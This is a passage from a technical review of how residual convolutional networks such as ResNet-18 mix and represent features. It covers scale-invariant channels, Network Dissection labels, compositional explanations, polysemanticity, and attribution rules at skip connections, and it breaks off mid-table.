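The same formula might be more useful when applied to one channel at a time. Here x and f would be the channel's In and Pre values across many photographs, with the average of each subtracted. A positive α would suggest that the block amplifies the old feature, and a negative α would suggest that the block suppresses it. Neither Oh and colleagues nor Longon reports this measurement, though Longon's rank correlations are close to it.

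### Adding a small and a large version of a pattern

The clearest candidates for real mixing are channels that respond to the same pattern at two sizes. Networks often learn several versions of one feature. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found circle detectors of many sizes in InceptionV1, with small ones in early layers and large ones in later layers. Such copies of a feature at different sizes are called scale equivariant, while a single unit that responds to the pattern at any size is called scale invariant.

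A residual addition is a convenient place to turn the first into the second, because it joins values from different depths. In ResNet-18, the widest receptive field of In in block 2.1 is 67 pixels, and that of Pre is 99 pixels. In block 3.1, the widths are 147 and 211. In can therefore supply the small version of a pattern and Pre the large one. Suppose In responds best to circles 20 pixels wide, and Pre to circles 40 pixels wide:

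| Width of the circle | In | Pre | Post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 pixels | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 30 pixels | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 40 pixels | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 80 pixels | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In and Pre each respond most strongly to circles of one size, but the finished channel responds equally to circles from 20 to 40 pixels wide. Its response falls outside that range, so "scale invariance" in a single block covers only a limited range of sizes.

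To find such channels, Longon used two criteria in 2025:

1. ReLU(Pre(X_In)) < Pre(S(X_In))
2. 2/3 < Post(X_In) / Post(X_Pre) < 3/2

S crops a 224-pixel image to its central 112 pixels and enlarges the crop back to 224, which doubles the width of everything in it. The first line requires that enlarging In's preferred image raises Pre. The ReLU excludes channels where Pre only becomes less negative, say from −5 to −1, because weaker inhibition is not evidence that Pre detects the enlarged pattern. The second line requires a mix ratio close to 1, so that the finished channel responds about equally to both optimized images.

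For example, a channel passes if Pre rises from 1 to 6 when X_In is enlarged, and if Post is 5 on X_In and 6 on X_Pre. The mix ratio is then 5/6, or about 0.83. Across the seven blocks, 77 channels passed:

| Block | Channels | Passed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 64 | 6 | 9.4% |
| 2.0 | 128 | 2 | 1.6% |
| 2.1 | 128 | 23 | 18% |
| 3.0 | 256 | 0 | 0% |
| 3.1 | 256 | 46 | 18% |
| 4.0 | 512 | 0 | 0% |
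| 4.1 | 512 | 0 | 0% |

The channels in block 3.1 that passed include detectors for cylinders at a particular angle (29, 113 and 178), a spotted texture (80) and a complex curve (215). The validation images support the idea that one channel can hold two features. None of the images that activated In most strongly were among the top images for Pre, but Post's top images often included some from each group, along with new ones. Two unrelated features would produce the same pattern, so the evidence that these are versions of one feature comes from the enlargement test and from looking at the images.

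No channel in block 4.1 could have passed, because all the mix ratios there are below 0.25. In 2024, Longon also counted channels without the ratio requirement, and still only a few passed in blocks 4.0 and 4.1. Receptive fields may be part of the reason. The widest receptive field of In is 211 pixels in block 4.0 and 307 in block 4.1, while the image is 224 pixels wide. This leaves little or no room for a larger version of a pattern that already fills the field. Block 3.0 has more room, with widths of 99 and 147 pixels, and a fair number of its channels passed without the ratio requirement, though fewer than in the neighbouring blocks.

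### How reliable the counts are

The 2024 study used a stricter test. Besides the two criteria above, it required that shrinking Pre's preferred image raise In:

ReLU(In(X_Pre)) < In(S⁻¹(X_Pre))

Here S⁻¹ shrinks the image to 112 pixels and fills the border with mirrored copies of its edges. Longon ranked the passing channels by adding the increase in Pre from enlarging to the increase in In from shrinking, after dividing each increase by the response to its own optimized image. If Pre rises from 1 to 6 and reaches 10 on its own image, it contributes 0.5. If In rises from 0 to 1.5 and reaches 5 on its own image, it contributes 0.3, for a score of 0.8. Channel 15 in block 2.0, which responds to small and large black dots, and channel 108 in block 2.1, which responds to patterns of straight lines and right angles, were among the top three in their blocks. Longon acknowledges that the top channels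 in block 1.1 looked less convincing.

Longon repeated the test with photographs, replacing each optimized image with the nine validation images that most strongly activated the same neuron. Twenty-three channels passed both versions: one in block 1.1, four in block 2.0, nine in block 2.1 and nine in block 3.1. These are stronger candidates than the 77 from 2025 because their behaviour does not depend on synthetic images alone.

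The counts are also unstable across the two studies. In 2024, at least four channels in block 2.0 met all three criteria with optimized images. In 2025, only two channels in the same block met the two remaining criteria, although dropping a criterion should never reduce the count. Both studies used the same trained weights. Longon notes that results may vary because feature visualization starts from random noise, and that is the most likely explanation.

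Neither study reports how many channels would pass by chance, and the enlargement criterion is not hard to satisfy. Suppose Pre has nothing to do with the pattern, and its responses to the original and enlarged images are independent and follow the same distribution, equally often positive and negative. In a quarter of cases, the response to the original is negative and the response to the enlarged image is positive, so the channel passes. In another quarter, both are positive, and the response to the enlarged image is larger half the time. The chance of passing is therefore 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. Real responses are not so simple, but the calculation shows that many unrelated pairs could pass. The counts are then limited mostly by the requirement that the mix ratio be near 1, which has nothing to do with size.

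Researchers could estimate the chance rate by testing X_In from one channel with Pre from another channel chosen at random. If far fewer than 18% of such pairs passed in block 3.1, chance alone would be unlikely to explain the count of 46.

Receptive fields may also cause false positives. In block 2.1, only pixels inside a 67-pixel square can affect In's centre neuron, so the optimized pattern should be mainly inside that square, which covers less than half the area of Pre's 99-pixel field. The enlarged pattern is up to 134 pixels wide and can fill the whole field. Pre may then respond more strongly because the pattern fills more of its field, rather than because it is tuned to a larger version. Longon describes the 2024 criteria as insufficient and expects false positives. He proposes comparing the weights, because if In and Pre detect the same pattern at two sizes, the convolutions that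 compute them should also be scaled versions of each other.

### Removing the scale-invariant channels

In 2025, Longon tested whether the passing channels help the network recognize objects at different sizes. The test covered blocks 2.1 and 3.1, which had the most of them, and worked as follows:

1. Replace Post in all the passing channels of a block with a constant, at every position. The constant is the channel's mean at the centre neuron over the validation set.
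2. Measure top-1 accuracy on the ImageNet validation images, both without a crop and with crops that remove 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of the image's width and height before resizing. The 50% crop makes objects appear twice as large.
3. Do the same for an equal number of randomly chosen channels that did not pass, and repeat this with ten random draws.
4. For each crop, divide the accuracy without the passing channels by the accuracy without the random ones, and average over the ten draws.

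If the passing channels had no special role in handling size, this ratio should be the same with and without a crop. It was lower for every crop in both blocks, so removing the passing channels did disproportionate damage on enlarged objects. The effect was small but consistent across crops and random draws.

The passing channels might be more important in general, perhaps because more of them detect parts of dogs, and many ImageNet classes are dogs. To control for this, Longon used only random sets that did more damage to accuracy than the passing channels on uncropped images. Such sets were rare in block 3.1, so Longon also allowed random sets there that left accuracy at most 1% higher than the passing channels did. This rarity suggests that the block's 46 passing channels matter more than most channels even when images are at normal size.

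This selection may have caused part of the effect. A random set that is unusually damaging on uncropped images will probably be somewhat less unusual on cropped ones, because its extra damage was partly due to chance. Suppose accuracy without the passing channels is 60% on uncropped images and 50% on cropped ones, while a typical random set leaves 62% and 52%. The passing channels do two points more damage than a typical set in both conditions, so in this example they have no special role in handling size. Now suppose the random set is selected because it leaves 60% on uncropped images, and half of its extra damage disappears on cropped ones, leaving 51%. The ratio of accuracy without the passing channels to accuracy without the random set then falls from 60/60 = 1 on uncropped images to 50/51 ≈ 0.98 on cropped ones. Nobody has measured how much the selection contributes in the real test.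 Its contribution could be negligible, but the measured effect is also small.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the addition makes these channels tolerate changes in size. Replacing Post removes In and Pre together, so it tests only whether the finished channels matter. If the tolerance comes from adding a small and a large version, removing only In from these channels should mainly hurt the recognition of small objects, and removing only Pre should mainly hurt that of large ones. The published crops also only enlarge objects, and they cut away the surroundings, which can make an image harder to classify for reasons unrelated to size.

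### Size tolerance without skip connections

Even a successful ablation test would not show that a network needs skip connections to combine versions of a feature at different sizes. InceptionV1 has no skip connections, yet it contains copies of features at different sizes, and some of its units merge other kinds of copies. Olah and colleagues describe a case in which an ordinary convolution combines units for left-facing and right-facing dog heads into a unit that responds to dog heads facing either way. A convolution could also add the small and large versions of a feature if the previous layer contained both. With a skip connection, the network doesn't have to compute both versions at the same depth.

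Graziani, Lompech and colleagues (2021), in *On the Scale Invariance in State of the Art CNNs*, compared a ResNet-50 with InceptionV3, a later Inception network that also concatenates its branches. They averaged each channel over all positions and trained a linear model to predict from these averages how much of a photograph an albatross, a kite (the bird) or a racing car covers. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always guesses the average. In InceptionV3, R² for albatrosses peaked at 0.84 in a late module and fell to −0.12 just before the class probabilities. The ResNet-50 gave similar results, and information about size was strongest after its second-to-last block.

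Both networks therefore carry information about object size through most of their layers and lose it only near the end. Some channels could still be scale-invariant, since other channels can encode size. The averages can also encode size even if no single neuron's activation depends on it. For example, a channel that is 1 wherever there is part of a bird and 0 elsewhere averages 0.1 for a bird that covers a tenth of the image and 0.5 for one that covers half. So the two networks could be alike in this overall measure and still differ in how their single channels handle size.

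Graziani and colleagues included controls of a kind that the ResNet-18 counts lack. Their linear model failed to predict object size when they shuffled the sizes before training it, and it predicted size poorly in networks with random weights. Training the network must therefore have produced most of the measured size information.

Longon proposes training two networks that differ only in the skip connection and testing how well each recognizes objects at different sizes. Li and Papyan made such a comparison but measured how whole blocks align rather than what single channels detect. No one seems to have published a replication of the mix ratios or the scale tests on another ResNet, so it is unknown whether the low ratios in block 4.1 are typical of last blocks or particular to this set of weights.

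## What late-layer units detect in residual networks

Longon worked out what ResNet-18's channels detect by looking at optimized images and the photographs that activated each channel most. This is slow for a layer with thousands of channels, and two people may label the same pictures differently. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) instead measures how closely the areas where a unit is most active match the areas people have marked as showing a concept.

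### Scoring a unit against labelled images

The method needs a trained network and a set of images with labels for what is where. Bau and colleagues merged several existing collections into one called Broden, which has 1,197 concepts, including scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Scene and texture labels apply to a whole image, and the others to individual pixels. One pixel can have several labels, such as "cat", "leg" and "black". Each unit then gets its label in five steps:

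1. Run all Broden images through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that only the highest 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge the unit's feature map to the resolution of the labels and mark every pixel above the threshold.
4. For each concept, divide the number of pixels that are both marked and labelled by the number that are marked, labelled or both. This is the intersection over union, or IoU.
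5. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU, and count the unit as a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels across the dataset, 4,000 pixels are labeled "dog", and 600 pixels are in both groups. Then 1,000 + 4,000 − 600 = 4,400 pixels are in at least one group, and the IoU is 600/4,400 ≈ 0.14. The unit counts as a dog detector even though it misses 85% of the dog pixels.

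The strict threshold in step 2 favours specific labels. Zhou, Bau and colleagues also tried looser thresholds in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version of the original study. With the looser thresholds, a unit for horses and a unit for paintings both matched the colour brown best.

In a residual network, the strict threshold can also hide what In or Pre contributes to a unit. If In reaches 4 on fur, Pre reaches 20 on dog heads and the threshold is 10, the unit is labeled "dog head" and the label omits its response to fur. This could happen often in the last block of ResNet-18, where all the mix ratios are low. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divide a unit's activations into several ranges and explain each range separately. On a residual channel,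 that might reveal a weaker feature from an earlier layer as well as the newer, stronger one.

People mostly agree with the automatic labels for late-layer units. For the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by other people. For the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, respectively.

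### Detectors by layer and by architecture

Late layers contain more detectors for objects and scenes than early layers do. In the same AlexNet, people described 2 of the 57 interpretable units in the first layer as object detectors, and 114 of the 194 in the fifth. Zhou and colleagues found a similar rise in VGG-16, GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1) and ResNet-152. The rise does not depend on skip connections, since three of these four networks have none.

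The comparison between architectures looks more favourable to residual networks. Zhou and colleagues counted the distinct concepts with at least one detector in each network's last convolutional layer. ResNet-152 had the most, followed by the others in this order:

| Network | Channels in the last layer | Layers | How old features reach later layers | Batch normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2,048 | 152 | addition | yes |
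| DenseNet-161 | 2,208 | 161 | concatenation | yes |
| VGG-16 | 512 | 16 | through every convolution | no |
| GoogLeNet | 1,024 | 22 | through parallel branches | no |
| AlexNet | 256 | 8 | through every convolution | no |

The networks differ in nearly every respect, so the ranking cannot isolate the effect of the skip connection. The top two networks are also by far the deepest and widest. DenseNet comes second without adding features together, which suggests that addition is not the only way to get many detectors.

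When the researchers widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 channels, many more distinct detectors appeared, while accuracy stayed about the same. Widening it to 1,024 or 2,048 channels brought no significant further increase. Width may therefore partly explain why ResNet-152 has more distinct detectors than AlexNet, but it can't explain why VGG-16 has more than GoogLeNet, which has twice as many channels.

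Batch normalization, by contrast, seems to reduce the number of detectors. Adding it to AlexNet reduced them considerably, although accuracy rose slightly. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalization makes it easier for training to mix the channels. If it has the same effect in ResNets, they have many detectors despite it, and comparing them with networks that lack it understates what the rest of their design contributes. But we can't infer the size of that effect in ResNets from an experiment on AlexNet.

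If we divide the number of distinct detectors by the number of channels, VGG ranks first instead. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the plain count favours large networks, but this ratio favours small ones because Broden has only 1,197 concepts. Even with a detector for every concept, a layer with 2,048 channels could reach at most 1,197/2,048 ≈ 58%, while a layer with 512 channels could reach 100%.

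The training task also affects how many distinct detectors a network has. Networks trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs, had more than networks with the same architecture trained on ImageNet. A scene contains many objects, so detecting them helps to classify it. The labels used to score units may add to the difference. A unit that responds only to the legs of wooden stools gets a low IoU for "chair" because it misses most of each chair, so it may not count as a detector. Fine distinctions of this kind help to classify ImageNet images, especially those of dog breeds.

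### Are single channels special?

Counting detectors channel by channel makes sense only if individual channels match concepts better than arbitrary mixtures of channels do. To test this, Bau and colleagues rotated the activations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. With two channels, a 45-degree rotation replaces the values a and b with (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2. If a detects beds and b detects cars, the first new channel responds to both. No information is lost, because the opposite rotation recovers a and b.

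Randomly rotating all 256 channels reduced the number of distinct detectors by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. Zhou and colleagues also retrained the layers above the rotated ones, starting from an accuracy of 50.3%. Accuracy reached 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it, so the later layers could use the mixed channels almost as well. The concepts had aligned with single channels even though the task did not require it.

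This supports reading late units one at a time, though AlexNet is not a residual network. Residual addition does not favor individual channels, because rotating In and Pre and then adding them gives the same result as adding them and then rotating the sum. In a standard ResNet, the ReLU and batch normalization single out individual channels, because the ReLU acts on each channel separately and batch normalization rescales each one separately.

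### Describing a unit by a formula

A single word is often too narrow for what a unit does. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, therefore described units by formulas that combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. They studied the 512 units in the last stage of a ResNet-18 trained on Places. The scores for unit 483 show how a formula grows:

| Formula | IoU |
|---|---|
| blue | 0.006 |
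| river | 0.08 |
| water | 0.14 |
| water OR river | 0.15 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 0.16 |

There are too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas used beam search, which keeps the ten best formulas at each length and extends each by one concept to produce the next candidates. Allowing formulas of up to ten concepts raised the average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099.

Some formulas correct misleading labels. Network Dissection labels unit 106 a bullring detector, with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula raises the IoU to 0.17 by adding volleyball courts, baseball fields, tennis courts and others, while excluding football fields. The unit evidently responds to sports grounds in general.

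A higher IoU does not always mean a better description, because the search selects formulas by the same score that researchers then use to judge them. Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, found that a three-concept formula had a higher IoU than the single label for 99.8% of the ResNet-18 units. They then used a different score. Among images containing the concept, it measures the share in which the unit's marked area touches the concept. The single label scored higher for 56% of units and the formula for 43%. This score is also limited, because it does not measure how often the unit is active where the concept is absent.

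Beam search can also miss the best formula, because a concept it drops early might have become useful later. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) presents a search that is guaranteed to find it. For every unfinished formula, the search calculates the highest IoU that any extension could reach. If one formula is certain to score at least 0.10 and no extension of "bed" can exceed 0.08, the search can discard every formula that starts with "bed". This rules out most of the possible formulas without testing them. On Broden, the search took about 96 minutes per unit, roughly as long as an ordinary beam search.

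Beam search missed the best formula for 9% of the units in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161. The best formulas scored only slightly higher, however. For the affected ResNet-18 units, they raised the average IoU from 0.073 to 0.077.

Two formulas with the same score can lead readers to interpret a unit differently. In one case, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", while the optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". Both have the same IoU because no image in the dataset shows a ball pit in a dining room. The first formula seems to imply that dining rooms suppress the response to ball pits, which the data cannot show. "Optimal" here means only that the formula has the highest IoU among short formulas of a certain form, built from the labels in one dataset.

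### What a formula leaves open

A formula such as "water AND NOT blue" looks like a recipe in which the network computes "water" and "blue" and then combines them. But it describes only what the finished unit responds to. At least three different processes in the last block would give the same activations:

| Process | In + Pre on muddy water | In + Pre on blue water |
|---|---|---|
| The block subtracts blue from an older water feature | 4 + 0 = 4 | 4 − 4 = 0 |
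| The block builds a new detector for muddy water | 0 + 4 = 4 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| The skip connection delivers a finished detector | 4 + 0 = 4 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The addition combines an older feature with a newer one only in the first case. In the second and third, the network may have learned the texture of muddy water directly, without ever having a separate detector for blue. An OR is just as ambiguous, because the network may combine the two alternatives in the addition or in an earlier convolution, or the unit may detect a single pattern that people describe with two words.

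Mu and Andreas do not establish how concepts form and combine between the layers, and they warn against treating their formulas as causal proof. To distinguish the three cases, researchers would have to measure In and Pre separately and trace the unit back to earlier features.

### Units with several meanings

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen units and their ten-concept formulas. They judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination of concepts and that the other 31% were polysemantic, responding to at least some unrelated things. For example, one unit that contributes to the scene class "clean room" also detects ice and igloos.

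The words in a formula are a poor guide to which units are polysemantic. For example, the objects in the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" all have vertical rails. Broden has no label for vertical rails, so the search could only produce a list of objects that contain them. Of the 88 units that Mu and Andreas considered meaningful, 28 had formulas like this one, in which seemingly unrelated objects share a visual feature.

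In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) measure polysemanticity without fixed labels. They collect the image patches that most strongly activate a unit and use a separate model, such as CLIP, to turn each patch into a list of numbers that reflects its content. They then divide the patches into two groups and average the lists in each group. The unit's polysemanticity score is one minus the cosine similarity of the two averages, so a similarity of 0.9 gives a score of 0.1. In a user study, the scores correlated well with people's judgments.

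By this measure, the last layer of the narrow ResNet-18 is more polysemantic than that of larger ResNets. The wider ResNet-101 instead has more redundancy (units with similar meanings). Dreyer and colleagues suggest that ResNet-18 has too few channels to give each feature its own. They found more than a hundred units related to dogs in one ResNet-50.

InceptionV1 has polysemantic units but no residual connections, so residual addition cannot be the only cause of such units. Training can also change what a unit responds to while the skip connections stay the same. Dreyer and colleagues compared two ResNet-50s, one trained more extensively than the other. The less trained network had a feature that responded to both mops and Komondors, a dog breed with a mop-like coat. The more extensively trained network had learned a feature specific to the dog.

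Vision transformers also have skip connections, but their units scored as less clear and more polysemantic than those of ResNets. Dreyer and colleagues attribute this to the lack of ReLUs in many transformers.

### Concepts in directions

If several concepts share a channel, a mixture of channels may separate them. Suppose one channel responds to beds and pool tables, and another to pool tables and slot machines:

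| Patch | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 1 − channel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Pool table | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Slot machine | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The difference between the two channels detects beds, though neither channel does on its own. This difference is a weighted sum of channels, which is a direction in activation space. A single channel is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0.

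Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, searched for directions that represent concepts in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places. Their method uses Broden's images without the labels and looks for directions of which only a few are strongly active at each position in an image. The directions should also be tied to the network's predictions, so that changing the activations until no direction indicates whether its concept is present makes the predicted class uncertain.

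Doumanoglou and colleagues then named the directions with Network Dissection. They compared 512 learned directions with the 512 channels and with 512 principal components, which are perpendicular directions chosen because the activations vary most along them:

| | Single channels | Principal components | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors (IoU above 0.04) | 414 | 180 | 407 |
| Distinct concepts | 204 | 63 | 264–269 |
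| Share of positions that activate a detector | 49% | 77% | 86% |
| Average precision of the detectors | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.81–0.82 |

The ranges cover two versions of the method. Precision here is the share of a detector's active positions that show its concept. The learned directions produce about as many detectors as the channels do, but they detect about 30% more distinct concepts and make fewer false detections.

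The principal components, which are a rotation of the 512 channels, match about 70% fewer distinct concepts than the channels do. The random rotation in AlexNet gave a similar result. So in this ResNet too, single channels are much better places to look for concepts than many other directions, though they aren't the best.

Doumanoglou and colleagues also measured how consistently the class predictions changed when they altered the activations along each direction. On a scale from 0 to 1, single channels averaged 0.69 and the learned directions averaged 0.61 to 0.63. The channels are thus harder to name but influence the output at least as much. The learned directions would be expected to have some advantage in naming Broden's concepts, because they were fitted to Broden images, while the channels were fitted only to the network's own task.

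Studying directions, which are combinations of channels, widens the search for mixed features in residual networks. If the skip connection carries a fur feature in channel 12 and the block adds an ear feature in channel 40, both channels look unmixed when studied individually. The direction "channel 12 + channel 40" combines the two sources and responds most strongly when fur and ears appear together, though the network uses this mixture only if a later layer takes input from both channels. Longon's mix ratios cannot detect such cases because they describe one channel at a time.

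### How much a label is worth

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), the philosopher Timo Freiesleben doubts that labels of this kind show much. He calls the 0.04 cut-off surprisingly low and says Bau and colleagues do not justify it. Even the best examples they show have an IoU of only about 0.3. He adds that only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit in the ResNet, while as many as 37 units match "airplane".

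How lenient the cut-off is depends on how common the concept is. Suppose again that a unit marks 1,000 pixels across the dataset:

| Labelled pixels | Highest possible IoU | Marked pixels that must be on the concept for an IoU of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 42% |
| 25,000 | 0.04 | 100% |

The criticism is justified for rare concepts, because a unit can count as a concept's "detector" even when 92% of the pixels it marks lie outside that concept. But the same cut-off is strict for common concepts, and a unit that marks only people could fail because people cover so much of the dataset. A low IoU is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many pixels the concept covers. The figures for ResNet-18 help a little. The average single-channel detector has a precision of 0.69, so it is usually right when it is active, but its recall is only 0.20, so it misses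 four fifths of the positions that show its concept.

Bau and colleagues anticipate the objection about the cut-off, noting that a different value changes the number of detectors in every network but not the networks' ranking. This supports the comparison between architectures, but it doesn't show that individual labels are correct, such as the claim that a particular unit detects dog heads.

The 37 airplane units may not be redundant, because units with the same label can respond to different things, such as wings, tails or whole aircraft seen from the side. In the ResNet-18 that Mu and Andreas studied, 15 units shared the one-concept label "pool table", but with three-concept formulas, 97% of the descriptions were unique. Longer formulas would differ more often even if the units were alike, because there are many more possible formulas, so unique descriptions do not show that the units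 do different work.

Freiesleben's more serious objection is that Network Dissection tests only whether a unit responds to a concept. For the unit to represent that concept, removing it should also impair the network's ability to deal with the concept. According to Freiesleben, a follow-up study by the same group found that removing units had little effect on overall performance. The average loss for a class was about 8%, although one extreme case reached 50%.

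Mu and Andreas have some evidence that their labels predict what the network does. Unit 483, labelled as detecting water that isn't blue, contributes strongly to the class "swimming hole", and colouring the water blue changed the prediction to "grotto". However, the same edit worked on several other networks, including AlexNet, and it changes the input to every unit at once. It shows that the networks rely on the colour of the water, but not how much of that reliance passes through unit 483.

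Having many similar detectors could also explain why a network loses little when a single unit is removed. If 37 units respond to airplanes, 36 remain after one is removed. Freiesleben guesses that removing all 37 would also do little harm, but reports no measurement of this. One could test it by silencing all units with the same label at once and comparing the damage with that from silencing an equal number of other units.

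## Tracing a late unit back to earlier features

A label such as "dog head" describes what a late unit responds to, but not which earlier features produced the response. Researchers find those features by tracing the unit's activation back through the network or by following earlier features forward to the unit. In a residual network, both methods need a rule for dividing each sum between In and Pre.

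### Dividing one activation between In and Pre

When a unit is active, the ReLU after the addition changes nothing, so Post = In + Pre exactly. Anyone who records the two values can therefore see how much of the activation came by each route, for every photograph and every position. In's share is In/Post, and Pre's share is Pre/Post. Here are some invented values for a dog-head unit:

| Photograph | In | Pre | Post | In's share | Pre's share |
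|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog facing the camera | 3 | 5 | 8 | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Dog in profile | 6 | −2 | 4 | 150% | −50% |
| Teddy bear | 2 | −5 | 0 | – | – |

For the dog in profile, the block lowered the value from 6 to 4, so In supplied more than the whole activation. For the teddy bear, the sum is −3, which the ReLU turns into 0. There is no activation to divide, but we can still tell from the two values that the block kept the unit from activating. Longon found such negative values in many channels of ResNet-18.

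Percentages become misleading when Post is small. If In is 6 and Pre is −5.9, then Post is 0.1 and In's share is 6,000%. For a summary of many photographs, adding up the values before dividing is safer than averaging the percentages. For the two dogs, In supplies 9 of a total of 12, or 75%, whereas the average of the two percentages is 94%.

Part of each value may also be the same on every photograph. Suppose In averages 1 and Pre averages 2 across the dataset. For the dog facing the camera, the sum of 8 is 5 above its average of 3, with In contributing 2 of the difference and Pre contributing 3. These differences measure the response to dogs better than the raw values, because a constant such as the learned shift β in Pre contributes equally to photographs of cars.

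The shares describe only the addition. Removing In at the addition would lower the first dog's activation from 8 to 5, but removing the same value from the block's input could also change Pre, since the convolutions compute Pre from that input.

### Why the shares do not chain through several blocks

In most blocks, In is the Post of the block before, so it can be divided again. Over two blocks, Post₂ = In₁ + Pre₁ + Pre₂, but only if neither ReLU has cut off a negative sum. Suppose In₁ is 2, Pre₁ is −6 and Pre₂ is 5. The first sum is −4, which becomes 0, so Post₂ is 5 although the three values add up to 1. Removing one value at a time, with the others held fixed, does not settle how to divide the 5:

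| Value removed | Post₂ | Effect of the value |
|---|---|---|
| In₁ | ReLU(0 − 6) + 5 = 5 | 0 |
| Pre₁ | ReLU(2 + 0) + 5 = 7 | −2 |
| Pre₂ | ReLU(2 − 6) + 0 = 0 | 5 |

The effects add up to 3, not 5. Any method that divides the activation completely has to assign the difference by some convention.

Pre₂ also needs tracing, and it has many more sources than In does. In the last block of ResNet-18, each Pre value depends on a 5×5 patch of 512 channels, or 12,800 numbers, and there is another ReLU between the two convolutions.

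### Gradient times activation

A simple convention multiplies each earlier activation by the slope of the late unit with respect to it:

contribution of i = Aᵢ · ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ

Here Aᵢ is the earlier activation and Aₖ is the late unit's activation. If a fur activation is 4 and a tiny increase in it raises the dog-head unit's activation by half as much, the fur activation contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2.

For a single photograph, this accounting is complete in a trained ReLU network. Each ReLU either passes its input or blocks it, and as long as none switches, the late unit is a weighted sum of the earlier activations plus a constant. Multiplying each activation by its gradient gives its term in that sum. In the example with Post₂ = 5, the first ReLU blocks its input, so In₁ and Pre₁ contribute 0 and Pre₂ contributes 5. The total is right, but the terms don't show that Pre₁ suppressed In₁.

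At an addition, an active unit has a slope of 1 with respect to both In and Pre, so the method reproduces the exact shares. Tracing back to the block's input is less clear because the ordinary gradient combines the routes through the skip connection and the convolutions. Suppose a channel's value is 3 at the input, and the convolutions subtract half of any increase in it from the same channel's output. The total slope is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the contribution is 1.5, the sum of 3 through the skip connection and −1.5 through the convolutions. A researcher can separate the two by running the calculation twice and blocking the gradient on a different route each time.

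Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) used gradient times activation in *PURE* to separate the meanings of polysemantic units near the end of ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. For each unit, they took the 100 images that activated it most, calculated how much each unit in the layer below contributed, and sorted the images into two groups by the similarity of these contributions. One unit split into "hairy dog" and "maze", and another into "lipstick" and "boar". Different earlier features can therefore activate the same late unit on different images, and averaging the contributions over all the images would describe neither group.

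In *PURE*, groups of photographs based on contributions matched visual similarity, as measured by CLIP, better than groups based on the late layer's activations. For example, one unit responded to vegetation on the horizon. Activations differed between its photographs partly because some contained boats or airplanes, which had little to do with the unit. Such objects change the contributions only if they affect the unit. But the formula in *PURE* uses the whole gradient, so when the lower layer is the input of a residual block, it combines the contributions through the skip connection and the convolutions.

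### Relevance propagation and the rule at the sum

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with a score at the output, such as the probability of a class, and passes it back one layer at a time. Each unit divides its relevance R among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is what input i contributed to output j. If a dog-head unit has a relevance of 10 and received contributions of 3 from fur and 2 from an ear, fur gets a relevance of 6 and the ear gets 4. The total relevance stays at 10 in every layer, which researchers call conservation. Gradient times activation is a simple variant in ReLU networks, but other variants use different rules for different layers.

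Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, worked out rules for residual additions. In convolutions, they count only positive weights, and they pass relevance through ReLU and batch normalization unchanged. At an addition, they compared an equal split with a split by size:

relevance of In = R · |In| / (|In| + |Pre|)

Pre gets the rest. They also tried giving the skip connection nothing when it only copies its input. For the dog in profile, where In is 6, Pre is −2 and the relevance to divide is 4, the conventions give very different answers:

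| Rule | In | Pre |
|---|---|---|
| Exact values (also gradient times activation) | 6 | −2 |
| Equal split | 2 | 2 |
| Split by size | 3 | 1 |
| Everything to the convolutions | 0 | 4 |

All four rows add up to 4, so conservation cannot be used to tell which is right. The split by size never produces extreme values, even when In and Pre nearly cancel. But it gives the block positive relevance for a unit that the block suppressed, so it is unreliable for judging whether the block added or removed evidence.

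Otsuki and colleagues tested the rules by tracing class predictions of a ResNet-50 back to the pixels of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. One test adds pixels to a blank image, starting with those the method ranks as most important, and another removes them in the same order. A good ranking makes the class probability rise quickly in the first test and fall quickly in the second. The score is the area under the first curve minus the area under the second:

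| Skip connections that only copy | Equal split | Split by size |
|---|---|---|
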